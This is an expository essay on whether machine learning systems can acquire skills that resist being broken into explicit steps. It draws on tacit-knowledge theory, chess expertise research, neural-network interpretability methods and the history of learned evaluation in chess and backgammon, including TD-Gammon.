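# Can machine learning systems acquire skills that cannot be broken into explicit steps?

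## The question, and what it means to break a skill into steps

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from examples, without a programmer spelling out how to do the task. Such programs translate between languages, recognise faces and play chess better than any human. People can recognise faces too, but they cannot say how they do it. The question is whether a trained program also ends up with a skill that neither it nor anyone studying it can set out as a list of steps.

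Long division can be broken into explicit steps: divide the leading digits, write the result above the line, multiply, subtract, bring down the next digit, and repeat. A child with no feeling for numbers gets the right answer by following them, and a teacher can point to the line where a mistake was made. Nobody teaches people to judge chess positions that way. A strong player can look at a middlegame position and think that White stands better, often before working out any moves. She can give reasons, perhaps an exposed king or a bishop shut in by its own pawns. But another position may favour the side with the exposed king, and a beginner cannot tell from her reasons which case is which. She learned to judge by studying thousands of positions and seeing how those games continued.

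Chess programs need this judgement as a number, which they compute with a procedure called an evaluation function. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed an early one, a formula for estimating how good a position is. Computing the formula's value only requires following steps, but we have to find out by trying how much of a master's judgement a short formula can capture.

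### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the general observation its usual wording, "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cycling and swimming. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or quite the wrong idea, and still ride just as well. Recognizing a face is another of his examples. Any description of a friend's face fits millions of other people, yet we pick the friend out at a glance. The British police of the time helped witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features, but used the composite picture only as one clue among others.

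Polanyi explained this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular movements, which she knows only through their result. If she turned her attention to the movements, she would ride worse.

Polanyi also conceded that motion studies can discover some of the movements that make up a skill, so an observer may be able to tell what the performer cannot. People who quote the slogan tend to omit this. He thought such studies were of limited use, because a person who has learned all the fragments still has to find the knack of putting them together, and a teacher's instructions work only because an intelligent pupil fills in what they leave out. His examples give good support to the claim that performers cannot describe their own skill, but the claims that nobody else could describe it completely, or that the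 fragments do not add up to the whole, need separate evidence. Later writers who developed these ideas include the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who described stages of skill, and the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge.

### How a network learns from examples

Most current machine learning uses neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is also a set of numbers. For instance, a picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high becomes a list of 784 brightness values. The calculation runs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total. In the most common design, it passes on zero if the total is negative. The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a cat.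 One run from input to output is called a pass.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training corrects them as follows. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and computes an error, such as the square of the difference. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the error: how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

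new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

It then repeats the procedure with more examples, often millions of times. This is called gradient descent. For example, Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small network with about 700 weights on 262,144 points in and around a hilly mathematical surface. The training went through the whole set 4,000 times. The network ended with a good copy of the surface, made from many flat patches joined at the edges, though nobody had specified where the peak or the crater was.

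A network can have a low error on its training examples without having learned anything general. As Freeborn recounts, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks can perfectly fit randomly chosen labels, which is possible only by memorising the examples. Researchers therefore test networks on cases kept out of training. A network that has only memorised its training examples does badly on these cases. Good results show that the network has learned some regularity, but not what the regularity is or whether anyone could write it down.

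### Three tests

The question is only worth investigating if "step" means something more than an elementary computer operation. Every program runs as a series of such operations, so if they counted, any skill a program had could be broken into steps and the answer would be no. A single pass through a chess network, for example, is mostly multiplication and addition, and anyone with the weights, a pencil and enough years could carry it out by hand. But that person would not learn chess from the arithmetic, and could not teach it or explain why a move was bad.

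Three other senses each give a test that a skill can fail. A skill is *statable* if the performer can correctly say how it performs the skill. It is *replaceable by rules* if someone can write a set of rules, short enough for a person to read, that performs about as well as the trained system. It is *separable into parts* if the internal computation divides into parts whose functions a researcher can describe and test one at a time. Long division on paper passes all three tests.

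Chess judgement may fail these tests, because the factors in it depend on one another. A bishop's value depends on where the pawns stand, and the pawns' importance depends on which pieces remain. *Holistic competence* is skill of this sort, in which each factor's contribution depends on many others, so that the skill fails at least one of the tests.

The second test needs its limit on length because, without one, every skill with a finite number of possible inputs would pass. Such a skill could in principle be written as a gigantic table that lists a reply to every input, and a table is a set of rules. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up its replies in a table like this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the machine under its usual name, Blockhead.

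Real networks raise the same difficulty. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for rewriting a network as a decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads to an answer. For the common kind of network described above, the tree matches the original exactly. Each unit in the network passes on either its total or zero, which amounts to the answer to a yes-or-no question. Once all those answers are fixed, the network reduces to one linear formula, a sum of inputs each multiplied by a constant. The tree contains the questions in order, with a formula at the end of each branch.

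An exact set of rules exists for such a network, but it is so large and complicated that nobody could learn anything by reading it. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M end points, so thirty units can represent more than a billion. Each question in the tree is also hard to understand, because it concerns a weighted mixture of many inputs. Monke and colleagues concede that their trees may be too complex to understand, and they instead summarize which inputs mattered most. There is no natural point at which rules become too long, so a result of this kind is informative when it gives both the length of the rules and the amount of performance they lose.

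### Passing one test and failing another

In practice, the tests can give different results. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) examines how mathematics tutors reply to a pupil's mistake. Wang and colleagues had earlier interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their accounts into a three-step procedure. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, 320 tutoring exchanges that included experts' replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. They then had GPT-4o reply to new mistakes using either this list or the three-step procedure. On a ten-point scale, replies guided by the list drawn from behaviour scored about a quarter of a point higher than replies guided by the experts' own account. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics, about ninety in each group,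 also did better with the list drawn from behaviour. The gap between their scores and those of expert replies was half a point smaller.

The experts' skill fails the first test, at least in part, because their account left out something they did. An outsider could put some of it into words, which is a partial pass on the second test. That result calls for some caution, partly because GPT-4o also did the grading. The advantage was mainly in warmth, because the extracted list included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. The untrained tutors' replies showed no detectable difference in usefulness. Both lists also went to performers who could already do the arithmetic and hold a conversation, so Polanyi's point about the intelligent pupil applies to them, as it does to GPT-4o.

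A system can have rules that it cannot state. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. In this sense, a system has tacit knowledge when it represents rules only implicitly and those rules cause its behaviour. Calling knowledge tacit therefore does not imply that there are no rules behind it.

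The third test can give different results for two systems that behave identically. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers gave the second the same layout of units, set its weights at random, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture.

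The two networks have little in common internally. The bred network has distinct units for the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the left-right symmetry appears early and persists. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. This network builds the skull from only 24 different intermediate patterns, which is close to a readable recipe. In the trained copy, the picture becomes symmetrical only in the final layer, and changing any one weight smears it meaninglessly. So a network can perform the task perfectly without dividing it into sensible parts, even though a fairly compact solution exists.

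Separability is therefore a property of a particular trained system and cannot be inferred from the task. It is less certain how far the contrast extends, because Kumar and colleagues worked with tiny networks and a handful of pictures, and only hypothesized that large models resemble the disorderly copy.

How a learner acquired a skill is a separate question from whether performing it involves steps. A learner driver begins with spoken instructions about mirrors, clutch and gears, and some years later changes gear without thinking of any of them. She learned through explicit steps, but it is not obvious whether her driving still involves anything like them. The opposite can happen in a network. Training adjusts the network in many small steps, none of which is an instruction for doing the task, but the trained network may still follow a definite procedure.

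*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, describes a well-understood case in a two-layer language model, a network trained to predict the next word or symbol in a text. After the sequence A B C A B, the sensible prediction is C. A component in the first layer copies information about each symbol to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. When the model processes the second B, a component in the second layer locates the position that holds this information and predicts the symbol there, which is C. The network learned this two-step procedure from examples alone.

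### Looking inside a trained network

Findings like this one come from a small set of tools, and how strong they are depends on what each tool can prove. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network takes account of an exposed king. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity. The researcher can record that activity for thousands of positions, label each position "exposed" or "safe", and train a small separate classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activity alone. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activity contains information about the king's safety.

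A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later parts of the network. The probe may also have detected something that tends to accompany an exposed king, such as the number of pawns left. A complex probe may even compute the answer itself from simpler information in the network's activity. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first result means little. Failure is even harder to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

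The researcher has to interfere with the network to learn what it uses. *Ablation* removes part of the activity, for example the component along the direction that the probe found, and lets the calculation continue. If the network now misjudges positions with exposed kings, and removing a random component of the same size doesn't have this effect, the network was relying on the removed component. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because a second pathway may carry the same information.

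*Patching* copies part of a network's activity on one input into its run on another. The researcher runs the network on a position with an exposed king, copies one piece of its activity into a run on a position where the king is safe, and changes nothing else. If the evaluation falls as though the king were in danger, that piece carries the information in a form the rest of the network uses.

*Steering* pushes the activity along a chosen direction, often the average difference between the two groups of positions. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic found a *feature* in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning a direction in its activity that responds to a describable pattern. This feature became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and at pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz report that when the researchers held the feature at ten times its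 normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature has a powerful effect on the output, but not how the model ordinarily produces text about bridges. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the network does not normally take, and that a direction that works on one kind of input may fail on another.

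To establish that a skill is separable, researchers therefore need to show both that removing the proposed parts destroys the skill and that keeping only those parts preserves it. A small set of parts seldom passes both tests. The sets that researchers identify typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour under study, according to Barez and colleagues, and the remainder may include unusual cases that matter. However, Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that a complicated enough scheme for matching activity to concepts can make even a network with random weights appear to carry out a chosen procedure. The separation therefore has to show up under a simple description, and the same method should fail to find it in an untrained network.

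## Human chess masters and the Dreyfus account of skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave the best-known account of how a person goes from following instructions to judging at a glance. They first described it in a report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), using language learners, pilots and chess players as examples. A later version, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004), describes the chess player's progress as follows.

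A *novice* learns features that anyone can recognise without experience, and rules for acting on them. Each type of piece has a fixed value, and the novice exchanges pieces whenever those captured are worth more than those lost. A player who always does this falls for sacrifices, in which the opponent gives up a valuable piece to gain an advantage elsewhere. An *advanced beginner* has seen enough examples to recognise a weakened king's side without a precise definition. She can use maxims such as "attack a weakened king's side", which the novice would not understand.

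A *competent* player, roughly a strong club player, notices more than she can take into account, so she chooses a plan. If she decides to attack the king, she concentrates on the pieces defending it and ignores weaknesses in her own position. She has no reliable rule for choosing a plan, so she feels responsible for the result. Stuart Dreyfus thought that she would improve further only if she took her successes and failures to heart. A *proficient* player, here a master, sees immediately what she should aim for but has to calculate how to achieve it. An *expert*, here a grandmaster, usually sees the move immediately too. She has learned to divide positions that look alike to the master into smaller classes, each with its own response.

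### From rules to cases

*From Socrates to Expert Systems*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, argues that adults who learn by instruction move from abstract rules to particular cases, the reverse of the traditional view that learners extract increasingly refined rules from cases. The paper directs this argument at Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Feigenbaum believed that experts still follow rules but have stopped noticing them, as people do with the steps of tying a shoelace. But when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge was threatening to become "ten thousand special cases".

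The brothers replied that this is what expertise consists of. An expert who has to produce rules goes back to the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. In terms of the three tests, Feigenbaum thought rules could replace expert skill even though the expert could not state them, while the brothers thought the skill could be neither stated as rules nor replaced by them. They predicted that programs built from experts' rules would be competent at best. They were wrong about chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Deep Blue won by examining enormous numbers of continuations, so its victory does not show that rules can capture what a grandmaster sees at a glance.

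Some evidence supports the emphasis on cases. The 1980 report cites an experiment in which 24 people had to work out which items to turn over to check an if-then rule. Only seven succeeded when the rule concerned arbitrary symbols, but 22 did when it concerned sealed envelopes and their stamps. These were ordinary people solving a puzzle, so a result from chess is more relevant. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports a finding by Bilalić and colleagues that players did much worse in positions from openings they did not play. The loss was about one standard deviation in skill, enough to bring a grandmaster down to the level of a master. If grandmasters relied mainly on general principles, changing the opening should matter much less.

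Some evidence also counts against a simple move from abstract to concrete. *Expertise and Intuition*, by Gobet and Chassy, notes that expert physicists approach problems through their underlying principles, while novices go by superficial details. Experience seems to give people both a stock of cases and better abstractions. Gobet and Chassy also find little evidence for distinct stages, since the same person can be fluent in one part of a field and hesitant in another. The brothers also revised their list of stages. The 1980 version had no advanced beginner and ended with mastery, and the most recent, in Rousse and Dreyfus's *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, has six stages. The stages are best read as a description of typical progress, and the claim about rules and cases does not depend on where one stage ends and the next begins.

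### Playing chess while adding

The brothers also ran an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international master (the title below grandmaster). Kaplan played a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one a second. Dreyfus reports that Kaplan more than held his own and that his play remained fluid and coordinated. Dreyfus believed the adding fully occupied Kaplan's analytical mind, so he concluded that Kaplan did not need conscious analysis to play well.

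One player can show very little about this. Gobet and Chassy complain that the brothers did not report how far apart the two players were in strength, how Kaplan played when he was not adding, or whether the unusual conditions disturbed his opponent. The opponent also had only five seconds a move. Kaplan could therefore have kept his advantage over this opponent, and even won easily, while playing worse than he normally did.

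Robbins and colleagues later got a different result in controlled experiments with many more players. The players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied their general control of attention. Intuition might still be enough for longer-term strategy, since the positions were tactical, meaning that they depended on short, exact sequences of moves. Gobet and Chassy think this is unlikely to explain Kaplan's results, because almost every game between masters has moments when tactics are crucial.

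### What masters remember

A rival account agrees that masters recognise good moves quickly, but explains this by a large store of familiar patterns. It began with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. He found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, although he had expected masters to look further. Masters were better at picking the right moves to think about. Their memory for positions was also strikingly better. After looking at an unfamiliar position for five seconds or less, grandmasters and masters could put about 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back in the right places.

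Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and then tried to rebuild them from memory. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage therefore did not come from a better memory in general. He was also not just remembering games he had studied. He recognised four of nine further positions, but recalled those only slightly better than the others, with 83 per cent of the pieces correct against 79 per cent.

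Chase and Simon's explanation was that short-term memory holds only a few items, but one item can be a whole group of pieces the player has seen many times, which they called a chunk. To find the chunks, they filmed the players and timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares, or be of the same colour and type. Across longer gaps, these relations were mostly about as common as expected by chance. The same pattern appeared when the players copied a board that stayed in view, where each new glance at the board marked the start of a new chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

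This is evidence that a master's perception can be separated into parts, although the master could not have listed them. Chase and Simon had to infer the parts from pauses because the process is too fast for a player to describe accurately. The first version of their theory was too simple. It predicted that all players would recall about the same number of chunks and that the master's would be larger, but the master also recalled more chunks, nearly eight per position against five or six for the other players. *Expert Chess Memory* reports a later repetition of the experiment, which confirmed the two-second boundary but found that masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

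Fernand Gobet and Simon revised the theory to allow for larger patterns, called templates. A template has a fixed core, such as a common arrangement of king and pawns, and slots for details that vary, such as which piece stands on a certain square. A program called CHREST shows how a learner could acquire templates. It moves a simulated eye over positions from master games, taking in at most 25 squares at a time, and uses a series of tests to find the closest pattern it already has. If what it sees agrees with that pattern, the program adds detail to the pattern, and if the two conflict, it creates a new one. Once it has enough related patterns, it turns what varies among them into slots. Nobody tells CHREST which patterns to learn, yet it reproduces how well players of different strengths recall positions. Gobet and Chassy conclude that strong players sometimes perceive the board as a whole,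 but build that whole from local patterns.

Random positions gave the best evidence that masters recognise small local patterns. If a master recognised only whole positions, scattering the pieces should remove her advantage, as it seemed to in 1973. But that study had only three players, so a small advantage would have been easy to miss. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage was small, about one extra piece recalled for every 400 points of Elo, the standard rating scale for playing strength. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent.) With positions from real games, the same difference in rating was worth about five pieces. A master who knows more small patterns will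 more often recognise one that has arisen by chance. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same tendency in music, programming and other fields, with experts ahead in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results.

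The recognition account explains how masters remember positions better than it explains how they judge them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that a position contains several chunks, which may suggest different moves, and that the theory did not explain how a player chooses among them. They thought that a master stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole". Gobet and Jansen's program CHUMP, a variant of CHREST, gave one possible answer. It links patterns to the moves that masters played, then chooses a move by counting votes from the patterns it recognises. It did better in positions that called for general judgement than in tactical ones, but without looking ahead it played poorly overall. Counting votes also largely ignores how one pattern changes the importance of another, which is what makes chess judgement seem holistic. Nobody has yet shown that combining such patterns so simply is enough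 for a master's judgement.

### How much slow calculation adds

If masters rely mostly on recognition, they should play nearly as well when they have no time to calculate. Blitz, or speed chess, tests this. Burns found in 2004 that blitz performance, at about five seconds a move, had a correlation of 0.9 with ratings from ordinary games, where players have about 180 seconds a move. The two measures shared 81 per cent of their variance, so blitz results alone could rank the players quite accurately.

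The 81 per cent figure describes differences between players, not the share of chess skill that is intuition. If everyone played much worse at speed, but by a similar amount, the correlation would still be high. Players who are good at recognition may also be good at calculation. To find out what slow thinking adds, researchers have to compare the quality of play with more and less time. Gobet and Chassy report that two such studies, one by Gobet and Simon and one by Chabris and Hearst, found that grandmasters play worse with less time, though still at a fairly high level. Recognition therefore accounts for much of their strength, but calculation adds to it.

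Intuition can also be wrong in positions that look simple. Textbooks treat the ending of king and queen against king and rook as elementary. Jansen compared grandmasters' play in this ending with a computer database of best moves. The grandmasters took on average four times as long as necessary to win, and often would have failed to win.

The Dreyfus brothers held that experts act without deliberating when things are going normally. When a chess master senses an opportunity that she can't fully see, however, she calculates a sequence of moves and then judges the resulting position intuitively. The brothers called an expert's reflection "deliberative rationality". She examines her first impression and tries to see the situation in other ways, in case she is stuck in the wrong one, rather than going back to the rules she learned as a beginner. Gobet later wrote that the brothers denied that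 experts search at all, which Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, called a caricature.

This reply is good but limited. Calculation has to stop somewhere, usually before checkmate, and the player must then judge the position she has reached. Chess programs similarly use search to calculate and an evaluation function to judge. But Dreyfus and Rousse also repeat an older claim that calculation is not crucial, since strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. The slower games are evidence against this claim, unless "crucial" means only that a master without time to calculate is still a good player.

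### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit, or unspoken, knowledge into three kinds and asks which must remain unspoken. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) sets out his answer and disputes part of it. *Relational* tacit knowledge passes from an expert to an apprentice without being spelled out, but further inquiry could put it into words. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Collins thinks this too could in principle be made explicit, because the body works by physical processes that science can describe. *Collective* tacit knowledge is the sense of what is appropriate that comes from living in a society. For example, a martial artist could defeat her opponent with a baseball bat, but everyone involved understands that this would not count as a win. Collins thinks only collective knowledge resists being made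 explicit, at least for now.

Collins put driving through traffic to a destination among the collective skills that computers would never have, but self-driving cars now do it. Chess judgement is mostly relational and somatic rather than collective, because the rules determine who has won, whatever a community thinks of the play. On Collins's view, then, chess judgement could be made explicit.

Collins uses the word "explicit" in several senses. Sometimes he means a longer description, a translation into a form people can understand, or a scientific explanation. But he also counts a skill as explicable if someone can build a machine that performs it. By that standard, chess skill is explicable once a network learns to play well, even if nobody can say how it chooses a move. Lowney objects that the layers between a network's input and output can be too tangled for its programmers to interpret.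 Collins answers that such a network can run on an ordinary digital computer, one operation at a time. But that is true of every program, so it does not show that rules could replace the skill.

### What to expect of a machine

The evidence from chess players suggests that a network trained on enough positions should judge them well in a single pass, without calculating moves. It should do worse in kinds of position that were rare in its training, and it should play better if it can also search. On the Dreyfus brothers' account, a short set of written rules should play much worse than the network. The recognition account is less definite about this, because a list of patterns and responses is a kind of rulebook, though one with tens of thousands of entries would be too long for a person to use.

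The two accounts differ more sharply about what is inside the network. If networks resemble masters as Chase, Simon and Gobet describe them, probes should detect representations of local patterns, such as pawn chains and groups of attacking pieces. Ablating one of these representations should damage the network's judgement mainly in positions where the pattern occurs. If the Dreyfus brothers' description fits better, researchers should find no such parts, or parts whose effects vary so much with the rest of the board that describing each one alone predicts very little.

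The comparison between human masters and neural networks has limits. A network that learns only from examples doesn't start with a beginner's rules, so it has none to give up. People may need chunks because they can hold only a few items in mind at once, whereas a network can process all 64 squares together. It could therefore reach a master's judgements without anything like a master's chunks.

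## Backgammon and Stockfish: learned evaluation replaces hand-written evaluation

For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand. They listed the things strong players look at, gave each a weight and added up the results. Shannon's 1950 formula counted a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each move available. The program worked out the total for both sides and took the difference. Later programs had many more terms, for such things as king safety and pawn structure, but the basic form was the same:

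value = (weight 1 × term 1) + (weight 2 × term 2) + …

Anyone can read a formula like this and see which term raised or lowered the value. Its weakness is that each term's weight stays the same whatever else is on the board.

For example, a bishop's value depends on where its own pawns stand. It moves diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour all game, and its own pawns on that colour get in its way. Suppose that a bishop is worth 3.5 pawns when none of its own pawns are on its colour and 2.5 when four of them are, while a knight is worth 3 in both positions. The player should keep the bishop in the first position and exchange it for a knight in the second. A formula with a single weight for the bishop cannot produce both choices. The program will always keep the bishop if the weight is above 3 and always exchange it if the weight is below 3. Adding a separate penalty for pawns on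 the bishop's colour doesn't help, because the exchange doesn't move the pawns, so the penalty is the same whether or not the program makes it.

The programmer needs a term that looks at the bishop and the pawns together:

bishop's value = 3.5 − 0.25 × (number of its own pawns on its colour)

This rule gives the right answer in both positions and is still readable. But it needs further corrections, because a pawn that can easily advance obstructs the bishop less than a blocked one does, and pawns hardly hinder a bishop that is already in front of them.

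The number of possible corrections grows quickly. Chess has 12 types of piece, counting the two colours separately, and 64 squares, so 768 yes-or-no inputs describe where every piece stands. One input might be whether a white knight is on a particular square. A plain weighted sum of these inputs has 768 weights. A weight for every pair of inputs would add 768 × 767 ÷ 2 = 294,528 more, and a weight for every triple would add about 75 million. Some combinations are impossible, such as two pieces on one square, and a great many make no difference, so the programmer has to find the ones that do.

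### A network with an expert teacher

Researchers made early progress on this problem in backgammon, where looking many moves ahead is impractical. Two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the first to bring all their checkers home and off the board wins. If a checker is alone on a point, the opponent can hit it and send it back to the start. Two or more checkers together "make" the point, and the opponent can't land there. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a turn has roughly 400 possible outcomes, compared with 30 to 40 in chess.

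Hand-written evaluation had some success in backgammon. In the 1970s Hans Berliner wrote a program called BKG, in which the weight of each term changed smoothly with the position. Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, took BKG as proof that a hand-written function could capture much of what experts know. BKG won a short match against the world champion in 1979, though dice can decide a short match. Written rules can therefore express how one factor depends on another, but getting these dependences right was hard and took programmers years of work with experts.

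Gerald Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski tried to get a network to learn to evaluate backgammon moves, instead of writing the rules for evaluation by hand. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* describes a collection of 3,202 positions, each with a roll of the dice. Tesauro, a strong player, scored some of the possible moves from −100 for the worst to +100 for the best, and the network learned to reproduce his scores. In play, an ordinary program listed the legal moves, the network scored each one, and the system chose the move with the highest score.

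The network received some ready-made features along with the bare position, such as the chance that the opponent would hit a lone checker. The best version won about 59 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a conventional program from Sun Microsystems. Without the ready-made features it won only 41 per cent. A network with no hidden layer, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, won 50 per cent. These figures, which have margins of error of two or three points, suggest that human concepts helped this network more than its ability to combine inputs did. Some of the combining was already built into the features, since the chance of a hit depends on where several checkers stand.

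Tesauro and Sejnowski then replaced their own features with the terms from Gammontool's evaluation. The resulting network beat Gammontool by 54 per cent to 46, which suggests that training had found a better way to combine Gammontool's concepts. Tesauro and Sejnowski were cautious about this result because the margin was small and they did not know how much work had gone into tuning Gammontool. The network also still received the bare position, so it had more information than those terms alone.

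In one textbook position, the network preferred the wrong move. White was far behind and had what was probably its last chance to hit an opposing checker. Hitting was essential, but the network scored it at 0.95 and gave 0.98 to a move that made a useful point. A person can reason that without a hit, the game will become a race that White will almost certainly lose. The network could not follow the game forward in this way. When Tesauro and Sejnowski added a bad score for the wrong move to the training set, the network failed to learn it, because so many other examples gave high scores to moves of that type. They had to add about 20 similar positions to correct the mistake.

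### TD-Gammon learns from its own games

A network that copies an expert's scores can hardly become better than the expert. Tesauro's later program, TD-Gammon, instead played both sides of a game, scored the position that each legal move would lead to, and chose the move with the best score for the player whose turn it was. Nobody gave it the correct scores, so it had to learn from a different measure of error.

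Temporal-difference learning, a method developed by Richard Sutton, gets that error from the network's own later estimates. Suppose the network puts White's chance of winning at 55 per cent, and one move later at 65 per cent. The later estimate is usually better informed, because the game is nearer its end, so the method moves the earlier estimate towards it. As given by Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the rule for each weight amounts to:

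change in weight = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (sₜ + λsₜ₋₁ + λ²sₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Yₜ is the estimate for position t, and sₜ is its slope, or how fast the estimate rises as the weight increases. The step size α is a small number, and λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

Suppose α = 0.1, λ = 0.5, and the game has reached its third position. The estimates for the second and third positions are 0.55 and 0.65, so the difference is 0.10. If the slope for one weight was 0.4 at the second position and 0.2 at the first, the bracket comes to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.005. The program does the same for every other weight. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White wins, 0 if White loses) replaces the next estimate. Over many games, these results also come to influence the estimates for earlier positions.

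The weights started out random, and some of the first games lasted thousands of moves, whereas people usually finish in 50 or 60. After 200,000 games against itself, a network with 40 hidden units that received only the bare position reached a strong intermediate level. It was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games with the help of hand-made features.

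Nobody gave the network a beginner's rules, but it went through an early stage that fits the Dreyfus brothers' account of beginners fairly well. In the first few thousand games, it learned principles such as hitting the opponent and not leaving a checker alone on a point. Tesauro found that a weighted sum could express all of these, with a fixed value for each point regardless of the rest of the board. This was already enough to beat a typical human beginner. The network later learned to value a point according to where the other checkers were. For example, the seventh point is useful for blocking the opponent and as a landing place while a player still has checkers to bring home. Once the others are all home, checkers left there are a liability. Tesauro doubted that chess would work the same way, because the value of a chess piece depends so much on the pieces around it that a program using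 fixed values for each square might play worse than a beginner.

He then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the self-taught network's inputs, which made TD-Gammon far stronger than any earlier backgammon program. The first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. A later version, which also looked a short way ahead, lost by one point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. Forty games are too few to tell who was stronger from so small a margin, but Robertie judged the program to be very close to the best human players. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that the network's judgement rivalled that of human experts without look-ahead and surpassed that of the best experts with shallow look-ahead.

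The effect of the features complicates any claim that TD-Gammon's skill could not be put into words. People could name those features and had written the code that computed them, and adding them raised the program's play from intermediate to master level. But nobody had specified how the network should combine them with the rest of the position.

Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, analysed dozens of the program's games and thought its judgement in unclear positions was much better than his own. He found it weaker in technical positions that a person could calculate. Its estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than many of the differences between good and bad moves. Tesauro explained that the positions a player chooses between look very similar, so the network misestimates their values by about the same amount and still ranks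 them correctly.

### What people learned from it

TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a single checker to a valuable point and hoping the opponent doesn't hit it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two checkers farthest from home more highly. Robertie published an analysis in which the program compared the two moves by playing each resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. This alone was weak evidence, because TD-Gammon also chose the moves in those games. But a few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and within a few years slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

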